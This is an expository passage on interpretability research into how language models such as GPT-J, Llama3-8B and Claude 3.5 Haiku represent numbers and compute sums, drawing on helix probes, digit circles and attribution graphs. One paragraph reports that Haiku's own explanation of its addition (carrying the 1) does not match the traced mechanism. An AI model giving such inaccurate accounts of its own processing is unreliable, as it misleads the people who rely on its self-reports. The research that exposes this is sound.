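If the helix is a general code for numbers, it should matter outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test in GPT-J on subtraction, division without a remainder, multiplication, odd and even numbers, and a simple equation. These are the rises in the score of the right answer, each at the most effective layer:

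| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

In subtraction, the helix has 95% of the real vector's effect, a larger share than in addition. In division, multiplication and the equation, PCA does better than the helix, so GPT-J must use some information about numbers that the helix leaves out. This is striking for the equation, where the model only has to repeat a. In division, the helix does no better than a smooth curve, perhaps because the answer depends mostly on the size of a.

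The result for a mod 2 is hard to interpret. The helix scores higher than the real vector, but all the effects are small. Even the polynomial scores 0.88, although a ninth-degree polynomial can't alternate between odd and even across 100 numbers. Much of the measured effect may therefore have little to do with whether a is odd.

The first five tasks must share a code for the first operand, a, because their prompts all begin with the same instruction, followed immediately by a. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the vector at a token can't depend on later tokens. The vector for 27 is therefore identical in "27+38=" and "27-23=", and the test measures how much of the information required for each operation is in the helix.

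Subtraction could work by turning the circles backwards. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 23 is at 108°, so 27 − 23 gives 144°, the position of 4. The model might do this with the same neurons that add, or with a separate set that uses the same circles, so using the same circles doesn't show that the two operations share a calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the later steps only for addition, and estimates of how many neurons addition and subtraction share in Llama3-8B conflict, so this evidence doesn't settle which neurons it uses.

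Multiplication does not correspond to a simple rotation on these circles, but it can in small networks that arrange the numbers differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks trained to multiply and give the remainder after division by a prime number. These networks seemed to use a mixture of all frequencies until the researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which are exponents of a fixed base. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents, which can be done by rotation around a circle. For example, dividing 3² by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 3⁴ by 7 leaves 4. To multiply 2 by 4, we can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1 when divided by 7, as does 8.

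This method relies on remainders after division by a prime, so it does not apply directly to a × 1.5 in GPT-J. But it shows that a network can have an orderly method even if it fits one set of circles poorly.

### Neurons as waves and as rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at single neurons. They kept 4,587 of GPT-J's most important ones, about 1% of the total, and replaced the rest with averages. The model still solved 80% of the sums. Many of these neurons had striped operand plots, like the neurons in the bag of heuristics, but Kantamneni and Tegmark described them with waves. They modelled the input that drives a neuron as

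N(a,b) = Σ_t [ c_t · t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

where t is a, b or a+b, and T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. Each c sets the strength of a term, and each d sets where its wave peaks. This gives 27 adjustable numbers per neuron to describe its response to 10,000 sums. When the researchers replaced the real inputs to these neurons with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on a and b separately, and later ones mainly on a+b.

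Nikankin and colleagues would also count many such waves as rules. If a neuron follows a wave in a+b with period 10 that peaks when the answer ends in 5, its operand plot has diagonal stripes ten apart, which they would label a rule about the result's last digit. A period of 2 gives a rule for odd or even results, and a period of 100 gives a broad diagonal band, like a rule about the result's range.

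If a neuron's input were a single wave with period 10 that peaks for answers ending in 5, it would still be at 81% of its peak for answers ending in 4 or 6. But if we add equally strong waves with periods 2 and 5 that also peak at 5, the total is 3 for answers ending in 5 and at most 0.5 for any other last digit. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit, including the rule "ends in 5", is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. So we can't tell whether the model has an algorithm by describing one neuron as a wave or as a rule.

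GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with both descriptions. Its wrong answers to sums are exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected failed carries, but answers that were 10 too low were not especially common in sums that require carrying. They point instead to the model's final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so 55 and 75 also score highly when the answer is 65. Rules about the last digit would raise the scores of those answers too.

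### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) also starts from a model's mistakes but proposes a different representation of numbers. When Levy and Geva asked Llama3-8B to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the model stored a total as a slightly inaccurate position on a line, it should be off by 1 or 2 more often. Levy and Geva proposed that it instead represents each decimal digit on a separate circle with ten positions.

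Probes trained on the residual stream can recover the digits of numbers up to 2,000, and were tested on numbers they had not seen. In base 10, they got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama3-8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%, and probes that placed the whole value on one circle got less than 1% of the numbers right. The base-10 result is more surprising for Llama, which has whole-number tokens, than for Mistral, which reads one digit at a time. In Llama, probes trained on numerals also recovered up to 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty".

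Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit from 7 to 2 should produce 325. The model gave the exact number intended in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and came close in about half. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases. The circles clearly have some influence, but the researchers had to amplify the signal by a factor of 19, and the model still usually missed the exact number. They accept that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

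The two codes are more similar than they sound. Both place the units digit on the same circle, which has period 10. For the tens, the helix has a circle with period 100, where the angle increases slightly with every number, and 38 lies at 136.8°. On a circle for the tens digit, every number from 30 to 39 lies at 108°. A number's angles on the two tens circles never differ by more than 32.4°, so a probe for one code could easily detect the other.

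Representing a number on a circle with period 100 handles carries differently from representing each digit separately. On the circle, 27 + 38 gives 65 with the carry already included. With separate digits, the tens add up to 2 + 3 = 5, and some other part of the model has to add the carried 1.

One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks favours a smooth representation of numbers in GPT-J over one built from separate digits. They fitted a circle with period 100 to all the numbers below 100 that don't end in 3, then projected the numbers that do onto it, and 93 landed between 89 and 95. If only the tens digit mattered, 93 should have landed with the other nineties. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama3-8B fit separate digits better, so the two models may represent numbers differently.

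### How widely the circles appear

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number-token vectors of every system they tested, including transformers, language models with other architectures and older methods that only learn vectors for words. The same periods appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

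A strong wave does not guarantee that remainders are easy to recover. Fu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, which places each number n on a line at

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (number of complete tens in n)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, separate from those with other last digits. With B = 31, the tens spread them along the whole line, and a linear probe does barely better than chance. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases.

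The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several small models on the same text and measured the accuracy of probes on a scale where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. Probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, they scored around 0, even though its wave with period 10 was stronger. When the transformer was trained on text whose numbers had been swapped for numbers from other documents, the score fell to 29. When each number was drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance, yet the waves remained. The model therefore learns usable remainders from the contexts in which numbers appear.

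Large models reliably learn remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Eight existing models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 5,000 times larger, all scored above 98 on each. Llama3-8B also scored 99.8 for division by 3 and 54.5 for division by 8. The helix has no circles with periods of 3 or 8, but Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in the same model that responds to multiples of 8. The missing periods might be one reason the helix describes Llama less well than GPT-J.

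When models learn to add, they can reuse a way of representing numbers that they learned from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained two of their small models further on addition, and the one first trained on normal text learned much faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that a pre-trained GPT-2-XL learned to add numbers up to 260 with 99.74% accuracy. The same network trained from scratch was less accurate and showed no sign of the short-period waves, but it reached perfect accuracy on new sums when given number vectors from a pre-trained model.

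Even so, models that encode numbers the same way may divide the calculation differently. In the trained GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues found that some components support all numbers near the answer, while others support all numbers with the right remainder. For example, the MLP in layer 33 supports even numbers for 15 + 93 = 108. Removing the short-period waves from MLP outputs did not reduce accuracy, and neither did removing the long-period waves from attention outputs. They concluded that attention mainly works out the remainders and the MLPs mainly estimate the size. In GPT-J, by contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute nearly all of the adding to MLPs. Because of this variation, the experiments on months and weekdays cover the individual neurons that write to the circles as well as the circles themselves.

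## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The bag of heuristics and the helix describe what individual parts of a model respond to, but they don't show in detail how one intermediate result leads to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku for one sum, "calc: 36+59=". They found that the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths, then combines them.

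Haiku gets all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right in this format, and it doesn't need the word "calc:" to do so. The researchers also studied a small 18-layer research model, which performs much better with "calc:" and gets 98.6% of the sums right. Both models have the same kinds of addition features, but the small model's are less precise, which may explain its mistakes.

### Building an attribution graph

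The method starts with the cross-layer transcoder, the trained substitute for Haiku's MLP layers. Each of its 30 million features belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there. If the signal it picks up exceeds a threshold, the feature contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The transcoder's version of the MLP output in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D(k→ℓ) · a(k)

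where a(k) lists the activations of the features in layer k, and D(k→ℓ) converts them into a vector for layer ℓ. Training brings ŷ as close as possible to the real MLP output while penalising the transcoder for using many features at once.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the paths through the graph. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a transcoder with separate features for each layer represents this as a long chain. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer features.

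On average, 235 of the features are active at each token in Haiku, or about one in 128,000. The normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so the transcoder fails to capture a substantial part of what the MLPs do. If it simply replaced them, its errors would build up from layer to layer. When the MLPs in the small research model were replaced this way, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions.

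Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, and the rescaling factors at the values recorded in Haiku. These corrections guarantee that the new version produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features describe Haiku's calculation correctly.

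With all this fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to t is the sum of such effects from earlier features, from the tokens of the prompt and from error nodes. An attribution graph shows each effect as an arrow.

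Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each arrow, scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix M. M contains the influence of every node on every other in one step, M² in two steps, and so on. The total influence over all routes is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of arrows by about 500, but often leaves hundreds of nodes.

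In the last step, the researchers manually group features with similar roles. In a graph for an invented acronym, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters, so the researchers treat them as one group. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Researchers outside Anthropic can make attribution graphs for open models with the library released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

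### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method in a companion paper and report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, including this sum, come from those successes.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that is active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happens through attention. For 36+59, the graph likewise shows information about the two numbers reaching the equals sign but not why the attention heads move it there. This matters less for a sum, where the main question is what the model does with the numbers once they arrive.

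Error nodes affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

The transcoder could also reproduce the MLP outputs accurately by a different calculation from the MLP's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the small research model and to its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

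Addition is an unusually easy case to study because the researchers could record every feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. Like Nikankin and colleagues, they used operand plots, which fully describe a feature's activity on these inputs. When they had labelled features only from examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5.

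### The last digit and the approximate size

The main features in the graph have four kinds of role. In the labels, an underscore stands for any preceding digits, and "~" means "about".

| Kind of feature | Example | Active when | Operand plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | _6 | a number ends in 6 | not applicable, since it is active at the number itself |
| Add | add _9 | an operand ends in 9 | horizontal or vertical stripes |
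| Lookup-table | _6 + _9 | one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9 | a grid of points |
| Sum | sum = _5 | the answer ends in 5 | diagonal stripes |

The path for the last digit starts with two features. The one at 36 is active on numbers that end in 6, and also on "six" and "June". The one at 59 is active on numbers that end in 9. Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the calculation happens. There, the "add _9" feature helps activate the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, which activates the feature for sums that end in 5.

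Another path estimates the size of the answer. It starts with features for numbers near 30 and near 59. At the equals sign, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. These labels are approximate because each feature responds to a range of numbers, and some ranges are wider than others. Ameisen and colleagues also show a cruder lookup-table feature for "about 40 plus about 50". Their full diagram has three paths, two of which estimate the answer's size with different precision.

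Together, "ends in 5" and "near 92" identify the sum as 95, though neither is enough alone. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any run of ten consecutive numbers contains exactly one. If the size path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only candidate is 95. The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but it still leads to the right answer because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 to any estimate between 90 and 100.

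The model combines the two kinds of information in a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95. This feature would also fit 97 + 98 = 195, so the model still needs the approximate size to determine the output.

The graph has no step for carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, which most people would do when adding on paper. The size path uses the full numbers, so its estimate already includes the extra ten. Haiku therefore avoids the problem that carrying poses for separate digit circuits, such as those Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

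When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same features as when the prompt contained only the sum. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Its description is therefore not evidence that it adds column by column.

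### Why addition takes more than one step

It might seem simpler for the model to go straight from the last digits of the operands to "the sum ends in 5", without a lookup-table feature. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single unit can't do this if it works by adding up its inputs and firing when the total exceeds a threshold. For the sum a + b, the total is

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

where u(a) is the contribution of the first operand and v(b) that of the second. A unit that detects sums of 5 has to fire for both 1+4 and 2+3. But

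f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because each side adds up the same four contributions, u(1), u(2), v(3) and v(4). If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. The unit therefore also fires for 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint.

Suppose that, as the first operand, 1 contributes 4 and 2 contributes 6, and that, as the second operand, 3 contributes 4 and 4 contributes 6. The contributions for 1+4 and 2+3 each total 10, and those for 2+4 total 12, so 2+4 passes any threshold that the other two sums pass.

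A unit can easily detect one particular pair of final digits. If "the first operand ends in 6" and "the second operand ends in 9" each add 1 to the unit's input and its threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both are true. A later unit can then respond to any pair whose sum ends in 5, which are 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8.

Haiku's lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also responds when the digits come in the opposite order, which requires an extra step. A unit that fires for both 6+9 and 9+6 directly from the separate operands must also fire for at least one of 6+6 and 9+9. The add features could solve this problem, since some of them respond when either operand has a given property. A unit that requires a 6 in either operand and a 9 in either operand fires only for 6+9 and 9+6.

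The constraint also applies to size. A unit for sums near 92 should fire for 20+72 and 72+20. If it got its inputs directly from the operands, it would also have to fire for 20+20 or 72+72, which sum to 40 and 144. This explains why the size path contains lookup-table features too.

The argument proves that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that it must be a lookup table. The Clock algorithm's intermediate step, for example, multiplies the operands' sines and cosines. The proof also assumes that the operands' contributions are added, so a unit that multiplied them would not have to obey the constraint.

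### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. They set each group to a negative multiple of its normal activity, since setting features to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect they have to overcompensate because the few features they intervene on capture only part of the mechanism.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path, including the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95. The size path remained mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Adding the 9 to itself could explain the 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 = 12 would predict.

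Both wrong answers are still in the nineties, as expected if the size path works separately from the last-digit path. The opposite experiment also supports this. Suppressing the features for numbers near 30 or near 59 made the later size features less active but did not affect the last-digit path.

Suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's prediction over about five neighbouring numbers. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had lost the last digit of the sum but kept its approximate size. A range of five is narrow enough for the last digit to determine the answer. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the prediction over a wider range, perhaps because the feature for sums near 92 was still active.

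Some of the agreement between these experiments and the graph is nearly automatic. The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so the immediate effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights they used to draw the arrow. They also usually choose the range of layers in which the intervention has the greatest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence because these artefacts don't affect them. For 36+59, that evidence is the answers 98 and 91 and the two spread-out predictions.

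### Connections across 10,000 sums

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. To find out whether the same connections could serve other sums, Ameisen and colleagues computed a fixed weight for each pair of features,

V(s, t) = ⟨ Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ), e_t ⟩

where d_s(ℓ) is the vector that feature s writes to layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that feature t reads, and the sum runs over the layers from s up to t. The brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two directions match. These weights do not depend on the prompt, but they leave out everything that attention moves between tokens.

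They can also be misleading. Millions of features share the residual stream, so some pairs have a large weight between them even though they are never active together. The researchers therefore limited the map to features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections then made sense:

- The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on, as well as 95. Which of them becomes active probably depends on the size path.
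- The "add _9" feature feeds lookup-table features for 9 with other digits, including 0, 1, 2 and 9.
- The feature for sums ending in 5 also receives input from lookup-table features for other pairs, such as 4+1 and 8+7.
- The feature for "near 36 plus near 60" receives input from "add ~62" as well as from the "add ~57" feature that is active on 36+59.

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is already reused, although only within plain sums. Of the 10,000 sums, 200 have one operand ending in 6 and the other in 9, and the feature can help with all of them. There are only 55 pairs of digits if order doesn't matter, so a full table for last digits is much smaller than a table of complete sums. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to the addition table for one-digit numbers that many people know by heart. The model has memorised facts about digits that apply to many sums it may never have seen.

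### From a bag to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses several intermediate heuristics rather than a single procedure with one definite result. Many features directly raise the scores of suitable answers. For example, the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 raises the scores of numbers that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

They present this as broad agreement with Nikankin and colleagues, whose rules about operands correspond to their add features and whose rules about results correspond to their sum features. They contribute the lookup-table features and the connections, and they suggest replacing "bag of heuristics" with "graph of heuristics". The difference is important because the rules in a bag have no order, while in Haiku add features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features. The parallelogram constraint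 explains why the sum features can't come first. An exact last digit combined with a size estimate that is off by less than 5 always gives the right answer, so these narrow rules can together form a reliable method.

The researchers also think their account is compatible with the helix. Haiku's paths for the sum's last digit and size look like high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm's separate calculations on each circle. Some features, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, don't fit on the circles because such numbers don't recur at regular intervals, but these features have little influence on the sums in this study.

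The lookup table may be partly a product of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some of the less important periodic ones may be side effects of a circular code for numbers. A rotation treats all pairs of digits alike, but the penalty on active features limits the transcoder to a few at a time, so it might well describe a rotation as separate entries for 6+9, 7+8 and so on. The interventions show that Haiku handles the last digit and the size separately, but not whether it finds the last digit with a table or a rotation.

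## One addition feature in citations, tables and longer calculations

To label a feature, researchers read passages that activate it, drawn from public text datasets. When Lindsey and colleagues did this for Haiku's lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, they found passages that contained no written sums, including reference lists, a table of astronomical measurements and a table of business costs. Often the next number could be expected to end in 5, because it would be the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

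### Working out the year of a citation

One passage describes ways of making porous structures from polymers and cites an article as "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The 36 is the volume and the 837 is the page. *Polymer* began in 1960. If the volume number goes up by one each year, volume 1 belongs to 1960 and the year of any volume is

year = (founding year − 1) + volume

For volume 36, this gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. The number to add differs between journals. The same passage cites volume 30 of the *Journal of Biomedical Materials Research*, from 1996, so the model would have to add 1966 for that journal.

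The attribution graph is for the short prompt "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", which Haiku completes with the token "995". The short prompt leaves out an earlier citation from 1995 that appears in the full passage, so the model can't get the answer more easily by copying the year from there.

In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from plain sums, along with two groups of features related to journals. Six of these seven items fall into two columns:

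| | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | add ~36 | add _6 |
| Journal | journals founded around 1960 | journals founded in years ending in 0 |
| Lookup table | ~36 + ~60 | _6 + _9 |

The fifth addition feature, for sums ending in 95, comes after the lookup-table features. Other features then promote "995" and numbers beginning with 99. The two lookup-table features and the sum feature also appear in the simplified graph for 36+59.

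The journal features act as the second operand. For a journal founded around 1960, they supply a number near 60. For one founded in a year ending in 0, they supply a last digit of 9, because the year before ends in 9. The simplified graph has no separate step for subtracting 1, so the subtraction seems to be built into the connections.

The labels for the journal features may also overstate what the model knows. Haiku could have learned from citations that *Polymer*'s volume number is 59 less than the last two digits of the year, without learning when the journal began. A feature for that difference would be active on the same journals as a feature for the founding year.

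### Changing the lookup-table feature

Haiku might also have memorised the year of volume 36, since articles from the same volume may appear in many reference lists. In that case, disabling the lookup-table feature should make little difference. The researchers tested this by changing the feature in Haiku itself, with these results:

| Change to Haiku | Most likely year | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
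| None | 1995 (98.6%) | 1994 (0.4%) |
| Suppress "_6 + _9" | 1997 (54.8%) | 1993 (22.2%), 1998 (8.5%) |
| Replace "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" | 1998 (66.6%) | 1995 (18.2%), 1997 (7.2%) |

The researchers suppressed the feature by setting it to minus twice its normal activity. Its direct effect on the output was weak, but suppressing it turned off the features for sums ending in 95 and for the answer "995", and the prediction changed. The feature for "~36 + ~60" and those that promote recent years stayed at their normal level, which explains why the most likely answers all remained in the nineties.

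After suppression, 1995 dropped out of the six most likely answers, which puts it below 1.8%. If suppression had only removed information about the last digit, 1995 should have remained about as likely as its neighbours. The negative activity probably pushed the model away from 5, but there is no obvious arithmetical reason why 1997 became the top answer. As with the plain sum, the exact digit the model gives after suppression is hard to interpret.

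The replacement is more informative because we can predict a particular answer from it. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should now end in 8. The size path still points to a number near 95, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 98. The model answered 1998, which would be the correct year for volume 39, and a feature for sums ending in 98 became active in the process. The researchers set the new feature to about its normal activity, whereas they needed six times the normal activity to replace antonym features with synonym features in another experiment.

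In the replacement experiment, 1995 kept a probability of 18.2%. Part of this may come from a memorised date, which the model could use alongside the addition. But the researchers also suppressed the original feature less strongly than before, setting it to −1 times its normal activity. The stronger suppression nearly eliminated 1995, so any memorised route is either weak or depends on the same later features.

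Changing one feature affects the answer both in a plain sum and in a citation, which is stronger evidence of reuse than the feature being active in both. Substituting another entry from the addition table also changes the year as predicted. However, the feature is a unit of the transcoder, which might use one feature to represent different groups of Haiku's neurons that have the same effect in sums and in citations. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the same neurons produce the effect in both.

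### Two tables

The astronomical table lists the start and end of each measurement period. The feature is most active just before the place in the table where the last period's ending minute appears. That period starts at minute 6, the earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicts that it will end at minute 45.

The table gives these times to a hundredth of a minute, and the last period runs from 6.45 to 45.34. The previous period lasted 38.74 minutes, and each is about 0.15 minutes longer than the one before, so a calculation from the full figures would also give 45. In whole minutes, Haiku has to add 6 and 39, because 6 + 38 would give 44. It must round the length up or use the decimals in some other way, but the feature's activity alone doesn't show which.

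The cost column in the business table reads $8,970, $8,970, $17,940, $26,880 and $35,820. The feature is active just before the last amount. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the cost increasing by $8,970 from $26,880, but that would give $35,850. The last two increases in the table are each $8,940.

The feature still makes sense here, because the model first has to predict the 35 in either amount. The feature probably responds to 26 thousand plus roughly 9 thousand (8,940 rounded up), which gives the right number of thousands.

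For both tables, the researchers started from the feature's activity and then looked for a sum that would explain it. A table with many numbers contains many possible pairs, so a matching sum could be a coincidence. The astronomical example is fairly convincing because the table has a clear pattern and the sum follows from it. But the researchers report an intervention only for the citation. Suppressing the feature in the tables would show whether the model depends on it there too.

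### How often the feature is reused

To judge how general the feature is, it would help to know what share of its activity occurs where the text calls for adding 6 and 9, and what share of such additions in ordinary text activate it. Lindsey and colleagues report neither figure. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say that the cases they chose to highlight are a biased sample.

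"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured feature sharing between languages by translating paragraphs into French and Chinese, counting the features active in both versions, and comparing the overlap with that of unrelated paragraphs. A similar test for addition could use journal citations. The addition feature should be active for volumes 26, 36 and 46 of *Polymer*, but not for volumes 35 or 37, or for volume 36 of a journal whose founding year doesn't end in 0.

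The examples could also understate how much Haiku reuses its addition mechanisms. A transcoder sometimes splits one mechanism into several similar features, so it might represent the same calculation with different features in two contexts. The researchers therefore call the generalisation they find "only a lower bound".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also suggests that this kind of abstraction emerged as models grew larger. It compares Haiku with a smaller 18-layer model and finds that Haiku shares more features between languages. It reports no such comparison for addition in citations or tables, so the claim about size has less support there.

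### A sum inside a longer calculation

In the citation and the tables, the model outputs the sum itself, but a sum is often only an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", a line of Python code that Haiku completes with "27". This calculation involves the lookup-table feature for 4 + 5, another entry in the same addition table.

In the graph, this feature directly raises the score of "9", which would be the right answer if the prompt contained only the sum. It also activates later features that use 9 as an input, including a multiplication lookup-table feature for 3 × 9, which promotes "27". The graph also has paths to the answer through features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9.

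The same features can serve both purposes because later features determine what happens to the sum. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "expression type" features that are active on expressions in which a sum will be multiplied. These features help activate the lookup-table features for both the addition and the multiplication. They also activate a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result.

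Marking the 9 in this way might stop the model from giving it as the answer. The marking feature's strongest negative effects on the output are on "9", but its influence in this graph is weak. The strongest influences against "9" come from unexplained error nodes, so the graph explains how Haiku can use the 9 in the multiplication better than it explains why Haiku doesn't answer "9".

The researchers report no intervention for this prompt either. A direct test would replace the feature for 4 + 5 with the one for 4 + 4 and check whether the answer changes to 24. They ran an equivalent test on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where Haiku first identifies Texas and then Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. Without such a test, the arithmetic graph is a plausible hypothesis about reuse and has less support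 than the citation example.

### How Haiku recognises that it should add

In "36+59=", the plus sign identifies the operation and the numbers on either side are the operands. The citation has no plus sign and doesn't contain the number 1959. Haiku has to treat 36 as a number to add, retrieve the right information about *Polymer*, and leave out the page number, 837. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how it does this in citations or in the tables.

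The lookup-table feature could become active whenever signals for a 6 and a 9 arrive at the same token, without a separate step that determines whether to add. The attention heads that bring those signals there would then determine which digits are added. If they brought the last digit of 837 instead of the last digit of 36, a different lookup-table feature would become active. But this doesn't explain why the heads bring those particular digits, and the graphs don't show why because they treat attention patterns as fixed.

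Another possibility is that recognising the context directly strengthens the relevant addition, since the expression-type features respond to the form of the calculation and help to activate the lookup-table features. Both mechanisms could be at work. In the citation, features for reference lists or journals might play a similar role.

A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to add attention to the graphs by calculating how much each attention head contributes to each arrow. The article's case studies confirmed some hypotheses that the original method could not test. For the *Polymer* citation, such a graph could show which heads carry information about the volume to the end of the prompt, and why those heads don't attend to the page number.

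### When only the prompt reveals the sum

Citations are common in training text, so Haiku can learn from it that the year depends on the volume and the journal. In response to Anthropic's research summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a commenter on the Alignment Forum asked what would happen with a hidden addition that was new to the model. If only several solved examples in an unfamiliar notation showed that the task was addition, would the model use the same "add _9" feature as in a plain sum?

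The commenter saw a difficulty in the order of the layers. For the "add _9" feature to be active on a new problem, the model must already have worked out that it should add. It could do this by adding the numbers in the examples and comparing the results with the given answers. But a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even when attention draws on previous tokens. The trial additions would therefore have to happen in layers before the "add _9" feature, using an earlier copy of the addition machinery.

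If models need such copies, fewer layers remain for the calculation. The commenter suggested that researchers could try to predict from the features how much this limits the model. A model might manage longer calculations when the task is obvious than when it has to infer the task from examples.

The same comment describes a way for the model to avoid this. It could apply many operations to every example, carry forward which ones matched, and then amplify the matching operation on the new problem while suppressing the rest. Then the ordinary addition features could do the adding, provided they were active before the model had determined whether the problem required addition. A test on Haiku would have to check whether the usual features are active at the examples and at the new problem, or whether similar features appear in earlier layers.

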